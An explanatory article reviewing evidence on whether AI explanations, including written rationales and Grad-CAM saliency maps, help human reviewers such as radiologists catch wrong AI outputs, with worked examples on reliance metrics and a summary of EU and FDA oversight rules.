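# Whether explanations and saliency maps help reviewers catch AI errors

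## What would count as helping a reviewer catch an AI error?

Many AI systems that read medical images, score risks or suggest diagnoses leave the final decision to a human reviewer, who accepts, changes or rejects each output. Developers often add an explanation, which can be anything that purports to account for the output, such as a coloured overlay on the image, a box around a region, a few similar past cases or a paragraph of reasons. Research on such displays is called explainable AI, or XAI. One of the main hopes behind it is that when a model gets a case wrong, the explanation will look wrong too, and the reviewer will look harder. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) describe this intuition in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* and ask under what conditions it holds.

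Suppose a radiologist is reading a chest X-ray with an AI tool. The tool reports a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and marks the top of the right lung with a red patch. She must accept or reject the finding, which is wrong because the thin line under the patch is only a fold of skin. The patch could help her catch the error by drawing her eye to the line. On a second look, she may see that it runs past the edge of the chest, which the edge of a lung could not do. But the patch could also make her more likely to miss the error, because a finding marked on the image seems more convincing than the word alone, and she may accept it faster.

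The common kinds of explanation give her different things to check. A heatmap, or saliency map, colours the regions that a method scores as most important to the output. Grad-CAM, a common method, computes these scores from a network's last feature maps and the gradient of the class score. A box marks where the model places the finding. Heatmaps and boxes are local explanations, since they concern this one output and not the model in general. Example-based explanations show earlier X-rays that resemble hers or are typical of the label, and she makes the comparison herself. A written explanation gives reasons in ordinary language, such as "visible lung edge with no vessels beyond it". A language model now usually writes the text, and the reasons it gives may not be the ones that led to the answer.

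Some wrong outputs are harder to spot than a skin fold. A prior-driven error, for example, follows what is usual or expected instead of what the image shows. A model shown a photograph of a banana painted blue may output "yellow" when asked for its colour. Similarly, suppose an elderly patient arrives in January with fever and a cough, and the referral mentions suspected pneumonia. A model that takes in both the note and the X-ray may output "pneumonia" although the lungs are clear. The radiologist has read the same note and expects the same thing, so the output does not surprise her. Such expectations are also right most of the time, so she will have learned from using the tool to trust answers of this kind.

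### Four outcomes

A reviewer can err by accepting a wrong AI output, which is overreliance, or by rejecting a right one, which is underreliance. The error detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the remaining share is the overreliance rate.

Vasconcelos and colleagues define the good response to a wrong output as correcting it, which requires more than rejecting it. In a yes-or-no task, rejecting a wrong output also corrects it, since a radiologist who rejects "pneumothorax" has answered "no pneumothorax". When there are many possible diagnoses, she can reject a wrong label and still choose another wrong one.

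*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Acting on doubts matters in a busy clinic, where a radiologist may doubt a finding but sign off on it anyway.

The four outcomes do not record what the reviewer would have concluded alone, so some researchers record a first decision before the AI advice appears. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does this. It separates people who keep a right first answer against wrong advice from those who give it up, and people who drop a wrong first answer for right advice from those who keep it. The scheme produces one score for well-placed reliance on oneself and another for well-placed reliance on the AI, and it lets a researcher see when the advice itself caused a mistake.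 But it has no category for cases where the first answer and the advice are both wrong. Prior-driven errors will often be such cases, because the same expectation misled both the reviewer and the model.

### How overall accuracy can hide the answer

Plenty of studies report one number, the accuracy of the final decisions. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some work skips over- and underreliance altogether and asks only whether person and AI together do better than the person alone. That is a fair question about the pair. It is a poor way to learn whether an explanation helps anyone catch errors, because overall accuracy is a weighted average of two effects that can point in opposite directions:

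change in accuracy = p × (change when the AI is right) + (1 − p) × (change when the AI is wrong)

Here p is the AI's own accuracy, and each change is the explanation's effect on the share of correct final decisions. When p is high, the first term dominates, so an explanation that only makes people agree with the AI more often will raise accuracy, since most of what they agree with is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues raise this doubt about studies in which explanations improved performance. When the AI is more accurate than the person, the improvement may come from better understanding or from blind trust in the AI.

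In an invented example, a tool produces 1,000 yes-or-no outputs, of which 800 are right. Rejecting an output reverses the answer, so it corrects a wrong output but turns a right one into an error. Without explanations, the reviewer accepts 90% of the right outputs and 60% of the wrong ones. With explanations, she accepts 95% of the right outputs and 73% of the wrong ones. With a different kind of explanation, she still accepts 90% of the right outputs but only 40% of the wrong ones.

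| | No explanation | Explanation that raises agreement | Explanation that exposes errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 800) | 720 | 760 | 720 |
| Right outputs rejected | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 200) | 120 | 146 | 80 |
| Wrong outputs rejected (errors caught) | 80 | 54 | 120 |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 80.0% | 81.4% | 84.0% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.53 |

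In the middle column, accuracy rises by 1.4 points, which a paper could report as a benefit, but the number of caught errors drops from 80 to 54. By the formula, the gain is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 13 = 1.4 points, because the reviewer makes 40 fewer needless rejections but lets 26 more errors through. The explanation has made things worse if a missed error is more than about one and a half times as harmful as a needless rejection.

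Whether an explanation raises or lowers overall accuracy also depends on the AI's own accuracy, p. If the reviewer's behaviour stays fixed, the same explanation lowers overall accuracy when p is below about 72% and raises it by 4.1 points when p is 95%. So two studies could find opposite effects on accuracy even if their reviewers respond to explanations in exactly the same way.

The last row of the table measures discrimination, which is how well the reviewer tells right outputs from wrong ones, regardless of how readily she accepts outputs in general. The usual measure is d′ ("d-prime"), from signal detection theory, the study of how people pick out signals from noise. To calculate it, researchers convert the share of right outputs she accepts and the share of wrong outputs she accepts into positions on a bell curve (50% sits at 0, 84% at 1, 98% at about 2), then subtract the second position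 from the first. A reviewer who accepts right and wrong outputs at the same rate has a d′ of zero, however high or low that rate is. In the example, d′ is 1.28 − 0.25 without explanations and 1.64 − 0.61 with them, or about 1.03 in both cases. With explanations, the reviewer accepts more outputs but is no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

Accepting everything, incidentally, would also have scored 80.0%, the same as the reviewer without explanations, and would have caught no errors at all.

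An explanation helps a reviewer catch errors, in the sense that matters here, if she rejects more of the wrong outputs and her discrimination improves. Discrimination is not enough alone, because a reviewer who accepted 99% of right outputs and 75% of wrong ones would have a d′ of about 1.65, well above the starting point, but would catch only 50 of the 200 errors. A high error detection rate is not enough either, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect one. If only the detection rate rises, the explanation has made her more suspicious of all outputs. That might still be useful in some settings, but it is a different benefit, and a plain warning might provide it.

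### What a study needs

Three features decide whether an experiment can answer the question.

- The cases must include wrong AI outputs, and enough of them. If a tool is right 95% of the time, a reader who sees 100 ordinary cases meets five errors, and one decision moves her detection rate by 20 points. Researchers can add errors on purpose, though then the overall accuracy figure no longer describes practice, and reviewers who meet many errors may grow warier than they would at work. The explanations on wrong outputs should also come from the method under test. An invented heatmap on an invented error shows how people respond to that drawing, and real heatmaps on real errors may look quite different.
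- One group of reviewers, or one session for each reviewer, must have the AI output with no explanation. A comparison between reading alone and reading with an explained output mixes two effects, that of the advice and that of the explanation. An unaided arm is still useful, since it shows whether the AI leads people into errors that they would have avoided.
- The results must come split by whether the AI was right. Without the split, nobody can separate the middle column of the table from the right-hand one.

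Two popular measures fall short on the third point. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* describes "switch fraction", how often people change their first answer to match the AI's, and "weight of advice", how far they move towards the AI's answer on a continuous scale. Both measure how much people rely on the advice, but they don't distinguish reliance on good advice from reliance on bad advice unless the researchers also sort the cases by whether the AI was right.

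### What the rules expect

Law on both sides of the Atlantic already gives reviewers a part in catching errors, and to some degree it relies on explanations to help them. For "high-risk" systems under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission's *Article 13* page, which carries the text as consolidated to 27 July 2026, requires designs transparent enough for deployers (the organisations that use a system) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Instructions for use must describe the system's capacity to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable". Under the Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, enable the people who oversee the system to detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly with the help of the available interpretation tools, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely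 on it, and disregard or override it. Neither article requires an explanation with every output or sets a share of errors that the overseer should catch.

These duties do not bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", moved their start to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU product-safety laws in Annex I. Cobalt, a law firm, counts medical devices among those products, so the later date applies to a chest X-ray tool. The Commission may also limit particular requirements where the product's own sector law gives equal protection.

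In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software, and whether software counts as a medical device can depend on whether clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance dated 29 January, interprets a statute that exempts some software for clinicians if it meets four criteria. The fourth requires the software to let clinicians "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data and the validation results, and relevant facts about the patient, including any missing inputs. It does not think software for urgent decisions can meet the criterion, because clinicians would lack the time to review the basis. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on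 automated suggestions, which can lead people to follow bad advice or miss what the system did not flag.

The X-ray tool cannot use this exemption, whatever explanation comes with it, because under the first criterion software that analyses a medical image remains a device. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that drafts a summary with a diagnostic recommendation from a radiologist's own findings, for a clinician to revise and finalise. If the same software also reads the image to generate those findings, the device rules apply.

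## Do explanations raise acceptance of right and wrong answers alike?

The European and American rules are based on the idea that people are better able to reject a bad output when they can see the basis for it. Researchers have tested this idea on product reviews, exam questions, prescriptions and competition entries, and have mostly found that explanations make people agree with the AI more, including when it is wrong.

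Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts*, made it well known that explanations can raise acceptance of an AI's answers whether they are right or wrong. They started from eight earlier studies in which explanations had raised the accuracy of people working with an AI, and reported that in every one the AI alone would have been more accurate than the person and the AI together. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87.0%. With a gap that wide, people would score higher simply by agreeing with the AI more often.

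### An AI no better than its users

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose items on which the AI was about as good as the people using it. In two of the tasks, people judged whether reviews were positive or negative, with 50 beer reviews in one and 50 book reviews in the other. The AI got 84% of each set right, while unaided people in pilot tests got 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews right. The third task was 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, where the AI got 65% right and people got 67%. The researchers recruited 1,626 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and ended up with about 100 in each arm.

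Every assisted group saw the AI's recommendation and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that most influenced the label according to LIME, a method that scores the influence of each part of an input. This is roughly a heatmap for text. No automatic method gave usable reasons for the LSAT, so the researchers used a test-preparation book to write a sentence or two in favour of each answer.

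On the beer reviews, people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence score got 89% right, better than unaided people (82%) and better than the AI. Those who also saw highlights got 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. But on both the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. With an AI that is right 84% of the time, a one-point gain on right recommendations offsets a loss of about five points on wrong ones.

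The AI's confidence score was hard for explanations to improve on because it already showed workers where to look for errors. In each set of reviews, seven of the AI's eight errors fell in the half where its confidence was lower. Bansal and colleagues tried to build on this with an adaptive explanation, which highlighted the evidence for both labels whenever confidence was low. People agreed less with the AI on those reviews, as intended. But doubting the AI helps only if people can then find the right answer, and their accuracy did not rise significantly.

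One of the researchers picked highlights by hand to set an upper limit on explanation quality, but these did not significantly improve accuracy over the automatic highlights. However, among workers on the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the hand-picked adaptive highlights rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only confidence scores.

### Reasons written by a language model

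A language model can supply an argument in fluent prose, whereas highlighted words leave readers to work it out themselves. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested such written explanations on 257 medical students in their clinical years at a teaching hospital in Hubei, China. Each student answered 15 questions about which of five drugs to prescribe. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave the advice. It chose the right drug for 73.4% of the 817 questions in the test bank. The students got 61.7% right without help on a separate set of questions.

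For each question, the student divided 100 points among the five drugs, saw the advice, and divided the points again. Some students saw only a recommendation, while others also got a paragraph of reasons. For a 68-year-old man with an old heart attack, for example, the paragraph compared his cholesterol and triglyceride results with the recommended targets and gave reasons for choosing a statin.

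Khanna and colleagues define accuracy as the share of points placed on the right drug. When GPT-4o was right, its explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points, from 87.4% to 93.7%. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, from 14.3% to 9.4%. Because the advice was right nearly three times in four, average accuracy still rose by 3.3 points. Over 100 questions, the explanations added the equivalent of about 4.6 right answers where the advice was right and removed 1.3 where it was wrong. They would therefore do net harm only if the mistakes the AI led students into were, on average, more than about three and a half times as harmful as the mistakes it led them out of. In medicine that is possible for some errors and unlikely for others.

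The exact sizes are not settled. *AI Transparency Paradox*, another draft by Khanna and colleagues on the same 257 students, reports a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6. It also reports an average gain of 3.2, although the first two figures would produce only 1.9. The two drafts agree on the direction of the effects.

The students recorded their views before seeing the advice, so the researchers could also split the results by whether a student's first choice was right. The percentages below are the share of points on the right drug after the advice.

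| Student's first choice | GPT-4o's advice | Advice only | Advice with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The reasons mattered most where the student and the AI disagreed. In both of those rows, they moved students about 14 points further towards the AI's answer, whether the AI was right or wrong. Prior-driven errors will mostly fall in the last row, where the reasons helped almost nobody reach the right answer.

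Half of the students saw the advice as percentages, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, instead of a single drug name. This gave some protection against wrong advice. When the advice was wrong and came without explanations, students who saw percentages put 18.2% of their points on the right drug, against 10.4% for students who saw a single name. With explanations, those figures fell to 11.6% and 7.3%. Khanna and colleagues conclude that explanations do more damage when the AI states its uncertainty, because a persuasive explanation resolves the doubt raised by the percentages. The evidence for this is thin. The loss was larger with percentages (6.6 percentage points against 3.1), but a related measure of how much weight students gave the advice differed between the formats only at the 10% significance level.

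### Screening entries for MIT Solve

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) is a field study of decisions that, unlike prescription questions from an exam bank, have no single right answer. In the study, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 early-stage entries to MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes the evaluators as 72 experts and 156 community screeners. One group worked alone, one saw recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4 without reasons, and one saw the recommendations with a written rationale.

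Evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to decide as the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejecting an entry. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), an earlier version of the work, reports that on subjective criteria people followed recommendations 12 points more often when they came with a rationale. One possible reason is that a screener judging whether an idea is innovative has no fact to check the rationale against, and can only judge whether it is convincing. Lane and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow the AI when its text was persuasive and its judgements were consistent across the criteria.

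The extra agreement did not improve decisions beyond what bare recommendations achieved. The study's versions differ on whether the rationales helped at all. In the 2025 conference paper, both AI groups did better than people working alone. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports on a later version in which bare recommendations improved decisions and narrative explanations did not. Evaluators who saw the narratives followed too many wrong recommendations to reject, and they made fewer of what the researchers call "productive overrides", in which a person spots a flawed recommendation and decides against it. The study counts a recommendation as wrong if an independent expert panel disagreed with it. This is a less reliable standard than an exam key, because a panel can also misjudge an unusual idea.

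### Empty and wrong explanations

If explanations work mainly by making an output look better supported, then an explanation that has the form of a reason but no content should have some of the same effect. Psychologists call these explanations placebic. Shymanski and colleagues (2025) found that users rated them as just as satisfying as explanations they could act on. Satisfaction is different from acceptance, though, and the workers who liked the hand-picked highlights on beer reviews were no more accurate with them. User ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation helps reviewers catch errors.

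Incorrect explanations can do harm even when the AI's answer is correct. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) asked 160 people online to sort buildings by architectural style. Participants got no help, the AI's advice alone, advice with correct explanations, or correct advice with incorrect explanations. The last condition separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of the answer. People in that group did worse both while using the AI and afterwards, when they sorted buildings without it. They also gave poorer accounts of how to tell the styles apart. Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect, since people had learned a flawed rule from the explanation and went on using it.

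A trainee who accepts a correct diagnosis of pneumothorax along with a wrong explanation of what gives it away may look for the wrong sign in the next patient. An error-catching study would normally miss this harm, because accepting the diagnosis was the correct decision. Wrong advice can do similar harm. Spitzer and colleagues cite a medical diagnosis experiment by Vicente and Matute in which people adopted the AI's errors and became worse at the task themselves.

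Two other experiments in their review compared sound and unsound explanations. Morrison and colleagues asked people to identify birds, and incorrect explanations led people who knew nothing about birds to rely on the AI when they shouldn't have. Cabitza and colleagues used logic puzzles and found that people were misled when the advice did not match its explanation. Such a mismatch is supposed to alert people to a possible error, but it did not reliably do so.

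### A shift in acceptance, or better discrimination?

These results have two possible interpretations. One is that explanations make people more likely to accept the AI's output whether it is right or wrong, without helping them tell the difference. The other is that explanations do help people see some errors, at least in some settings, but this benefit is small and often outweighed because explanations also make people more likely to accept wrong outputs.

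Khanna and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that explanations raise acceptance of right and wrong answers alike. They inferred how accurate each student believed the AI to be from how far the student's points moved towards its recommendation. If that figure was above GPT-4o's true accuracy of about 73%, the student had given the advice too much weight. Without reasons, students gave the advice too much weight in 78.2% of cases when it was right and 69.6% when it was wrong. With reasons, the figures were 83.7% and 76.6%. Counting these cases as acceptance gives a rough d′ of 0.27 without reasons and 0.26 with them. By that measure, the reasons made students rely on the AI more in both situations and barely changed their already poor ability to tell right advice from wrong.

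The likely cause is that the AI's text is as fluent when it is wrong as when it is right. Khanna and colleagues assume this in their mathematical model, and they add in *AI Transparency Paradox* that the explanations for right and wrong advice did not differ significantly in the richness of their content. They contrast this with work by Graeber and colleagues, in which explanations between people favoured the spread of right answers because people who were right tended to explain themselves more richly. If an AI's explanations look the same either way, readers have no such difference to notice, and asking them to read more carefully will not help much.

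Bansal and colleagues' results on book reviews support the view that explanations help people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Explaining the recommended label raised accuracy on wrong recommendations by 5% compared with showing the confidence score alone, whereas it lowered that accuracy on beer reviews and the LSAT. The researchers point out that most unaided people got these particular book reviews right. Workers also learned after each review whether they had been correct, so they could see the AI's mistakes and may have learned to rely on it less. This only partly explains the gain, because the workers who saw confidence scores alone had the same reviews and the same feedback. The highlights may have helped a little, or the difference may be chance. Each person saw eight wrong recommendations, so a 5% improvement is less than half an error per person.

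In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues found evidence that explanations can both help and harm in the same experiment. They had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help, with or without an explanation of which features had driven its output, and counted how often people dropped a right first answer for a wrong recommendation. People who found the AI more transparent made this mistake less often, other things equal. But they also thought the AI was more competent and bore more of the responsibility, and both beliefs were associated with making the mistake more often. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but only measured trust and responsibility, so separating the helpful and harmful effects depends on their statistical model being right. These opposing effects could plausibly explain why studies disagree, since a change in the task could strengthen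 one and weaken the other.

How hard an explanation is to check seems to matter. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading-comprehension experiment in which checking the AI's summary and explanation took as much work as reading the passage, and people accepted the AI's answer. Vasconcelos argues there that people engage more with an explanation that is simpler than the task, and she and her colleagues reduced overreliance in maze experiments built on that idea.

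Most of these results fit the view that explanations raise acceptance of right and wrong answers alike, and the fit is best for the written rationales of language models. The view that explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones seems to hold only where people can recognise the AI's mistakes and checking takes little effort.

### Crowd workers and professionals

One objection is that these participants differ from expert reviewers such as radiologists. Bansal and colleagues' workers spent about 17 seconds on each review, and their mistakes about beer harmed nobody. A radiologist has years of training and puts her name on the report. Matschak and colleagues expect responsibility to shift towards the AI most easily when a single decision has little consequence for the person making it, which is not her situation. In the bird experiment, the wrong explanations misled the people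 who lacked knowledge of the subject.

The crowd workers had reason to be careful. They earned money for each right answer and a bonus for passing 90%, which they could not reach by copying an AI that was right 84% of the time. The same pattern also appeared among better-qualified people. The rationales for MIT Solve entries influenced experts and non-experts similarly. Among the medical students, Khanna and colleagues found that the most competent ones who were also suitably unsure of themselves gained only 3.6 points from the reasons when the advice was right and lost 12.4 when it was wrong. This exploratory subgroup analysis needs repeating, but it suggests that expertise may not protect people. These students' knowledge may let them follow a good argument for the wrong drug.

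Neither group had much to check the explanation against, however. The students had a paragraph of patient details and their own memory, and the MIT Solve evaluators had a written proposal. A radiologist can check the marked spot on the image itself. Marked images could therefore help reviewers catch errors more than written reasons do, if the mark leads the radiologist to look. Experiments that gave clinicians marked images test this better than any experiment with beer reviews.

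## What does a heatmap show, and does it differ when the model is wrong?

A red patch on an X-ray shows the radiologist where to look. Whether it can also warn her that the finding is wrong depends on how the software makes the patch and whether patches look different when the finding is wrong. Researchers have mostly evaluated heatmaps on correct outputs, so the evidence about incorrect ones is recent and fairly thin.

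### How Grad-CAM works

Many X-ray classifiers are convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the image, then pass further filters over the results, through many layers. Each filter in the last layer produces a feature map, or channel, which is a small grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. DenseNet-121, a common choice for chest X-rays, turns an image of 320 by 320 pixels into 1,024 feature maps of ten by ten cells. The network learns the patterns during training, and one may correspond to a sharp edge, a texture, or nothing that a radiologist has a name for.

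Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, showed how to turn these grids into a picture:

1. The software takes the class to explain, say pneumothorax, and the network's raw score for it, which is the number before the network converts it into a probability.
2. For every cell of every feature map, it calculates how much the score would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly. This is the gradient. The average gradient across a feature map's cells becomes that feature map's weight.
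3. It multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds the results, cell by cell, into one grid.
4. It sets the negative cells of that grid to zero.
5. It enlarges the grid to the size of the X-ray, smoothing between cells, and lays it over the image in colour.

In symbols, with y for the score and A_k for the k-th feature map:

weight_k = average over cells of ∂y/∂A_k

heatmap = max(0, Σ_k weight_k × A_k)

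Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative cells because they wanted only the regions that raise the score, and they thought negative cells probably belonged to other classes. Maps that kept these cells sometimes spread beyond the object. With the cells removed, a photograph of a cat and a dog gives a map over the cat for "cat" and over the dog for "dog", whereas some older methods gave almost the same picture for both.

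A ten-by-ten heatmap stretched over a full-size chest film is coarse. Each cell is about 3.5 to 4 centimetres across, while a lung nodule is usually defined as at most 3 centimetres across. The highlighted patch has a smooth outline because the last step enlarges the grid, and that outline does not trace the edge of anything in the lung.

### The score, spread over the image

DenseNet-121 and similar networks compute the score by averaging each of the last feature maps into one number, multiplying each average by a weight learned for the class, and adding up the products and a constant called the bias. The gradient in step 2 is therefore the same in every cell of a feature map and equals the learned weight divided by the number of cells. As a result, Grad-CAM's grid before step 4 is the same, apart from scale, as the class activation map, an older method that multiplies the feature maps directly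 by the learned weights.

Write z for the score, b for the bias, and H and W for the number of rows and columns in the grid. Averaging each feature map and then weighting the averages gives the same number as weighting the feature maps and then averaging the combined map M, so

z = b + (sum of M over all cells) / HW

which rearranges to

sum of M over all cells = HW × (z − b).

For example, a network might have two feature maps of two by two cells each, with learned weights of 1 and 0.5 and a bias of −0.5.

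| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature map | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second feature map | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Class map (1 × first + 0.5 × second) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

The score is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.0, which gives a probability of 73%. The cells of the class map add up to 6, which equals 4 × (1.0 + 0.5). *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) concludes from this identity that the map spatially rearranges evidence the score already summarises. The map is therefore not an independent check on the score.

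Suppose the 4 in the top left comes from a real pneumothorax in one patient and from a skin fold in another, because the fold activates the same filter just as strongly. Both patients get a score of 1.0 and the same map.

The overlay the radiologist sees contains less information than the full class map. Software usually rescales the colours so that the strongest cell is always bright red. If every value in both feature maps were halved, the score would fall to 0.25, a probability of 56%, but the picture would look the same. It would also look the same at a quarter of the original values, where the score would be −0.125 and the probability 47%. The overlay also hides evidence against the finding. For example, a third feature map with a weight of −0.5 might respond to blood vessels running out to the chest wall, which would count against a pneumothorax. If that map had a 4 in the bottom right,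 that cell of the class map would become 1 − 2 = −1 and the score would drop to 0.5. Step 4 would then replace the −1 with zero, hiding the cell that someone looking for a mistake would probably most want to see.

The map adds location to the score. If the 4 were in the top right, the score would still be 1.0, but a radiologist who saw that the top right lay outside the patient's body would have good reason to doubt the finding. Networks sometimes rely on irrelevant parts of an image, and heatmaps can expose some of these cases. But heatmaps work as a general safeguard only if the evidence behind wrong outputs tends to be in different places from the evidence behind right ones.

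LIME and SHAP calculate their scores in other ways. LIME, which produced the word highlights in the experiments on beer and book reviews, divides an image into patches of similar pixels, blanks out random selections of them, and records the model's output each time. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the output from the patches left visible, and each patch's weight is its importance. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a joint payoff among players by averaging what each one adds over all the orders in which they could join. The pixels are the players and the model's score is the payoff. An exact calculation is impractical for an image, so Chapagai and colleagues used an approximation that compares the X-ray with 50 others. SHAP values add up to the difference between this image's score and the average score of the comparison images, so they also divide up the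 score. All three methods describe how the network responded to the image, and none adds information about the patient that the network lacked.

### Maps that ignore the model

A heatmap cannot expose a model's mistake unless it depends on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this dependence in two ways and found that some popular methods lacked it. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps as they went. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised the wrong labels. It matched those labels on more than 95% of the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. If a method draws the same map for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, the map cannot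 be explaining anything about how images relate to labels.

Grad-CAM passed both tests, as did the plain gradient, which colours each pixel by how much a small change to it would affect the score. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced almost the same picture however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues scrambled. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map to get finer detail. This was a problem for the earlier work of Selvaraju and colleagues, who had used Guided Grad-CAM in the human studies they offered as evidence that such pictures help people judge a network.

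With two other methods, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of the network had lost their trained weights, even though the positive and negative values in the map were no longer related to the originals. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which finds outlines in an image without a trained model, and its output looked strikingly like some of the heatmaps. They warned against judging heatmaps by eye, as radiologists have to do.

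Later researchers became more careful about what the tests prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight test depend on the images. It used images with more than one object and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. The maps then fell on the object that decided the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed. This makes sense because in a photograph of a single bird, almost any method will mark the bird, whatever the network has learned. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) still uses the weight test, but only as a "complementary diagnostic tool", and cites the problems described in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a method must pass both tests to count as an explanation, but a method that passes both can still be uninformative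 for the task at hand.

A faithful heatmap shows what the network learned, including its mistakes. If the network learned to confuse skin folds with the edge of a collapsed lung, the map will mark the fold.

### Maps that miss the finding

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested whether heatmaps fall on the disease. They compared seven methods on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital, for ten findings such as pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the reference. Three others marked the same images so that the researchers could compare the heatmaps with human performance.

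They used two measures. Intersection over union is the area shared by the heatmap and the reference outline, divided by the total area they cover, so it is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The hit rate is more lenient, since a heatmap counts as a hit if its hottest pixel lies inside the outline. In one of their examples, a heatmap for an effusion had an intersection over union of just 0.078 but still counted as a hit.

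Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121 did best among the automatic methods but worse than the radiologists. In a 2022 version of the preprint, its overlap score was about a quarter lower than theirs and its hit rate 29% lower, averaged over the ten findings. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places at once. For lung lesions, the hit rate was 66% lower than the radiologists'. Good classification did not guarantee good localisation. The model recognised support devices such as tubes and lines with an area under the curve of 0.969, where 1 is perfect, but its hottest pixel fell on the device only 36% of the time. Grad-CAM did beat the radiologists on overlap for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and atelectasis (partly collapsed lung). Saporta and colleagues point out that a poor map may be the fault of the method or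 of the model, so a map that misses the lesion could be misrepresenting sound reasoning or accurately showing unsound reasoning.

The researchers reported the main comparison only on images where the model had correctly found the disease, so that the model's mistakes would not lower the heatmaps' scores. That is a sensible way to measure localisation, but it doesn't show how a map looks when the disease is absent. Grad-CAM also located findings better when the model was more confident, so the confidence score already gives the radiologist some of the information in a well-placed patch.

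Later models have improved on some of the weakest results but have not closed the gap. *CLARiTy* (2025) describes a vision transformer, a kind of network that cuts the image into small squares and learns which ones to attend to, with a separate learned element for each disease. It scored 0.154 for locating nodules, while none of the methods it was compared with scored above 0.013. Larger networks do not reliably fix the problem, according to *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026).

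Chapagai and colleagues repeated the comparison with radiologists on 520 findings from the Stanford images. The hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Radiologists who marked the most representative point were inside the outline for 88.8%. Among the Stanford findings that DenseNet-121 had correctly reported, its hit rate was 68.7%. A radiologist who rejected the output whenever she saw nothing at the hottest point could therefore reject up to about three in ten correct findings.

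### Maps on wrong outputs

Studies that ask clinicians whether heatmaps look sensible often leave out the model's errors. In *PulmoX-Net*, a paper on a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps, all from images the model had classified correctly. They found that 95% corresponded fully or partly with the expected site of the abnormality, and they rated the maps 4.39 out of 5 on average for clinical plausibility. Because the review included no misclassified images, it doesn't show whether a map's plausibility helps clinicians spot errors. It would help a great deal if maps from misclassified images scored much lower, such as 2, but not if they scored about 4.3.

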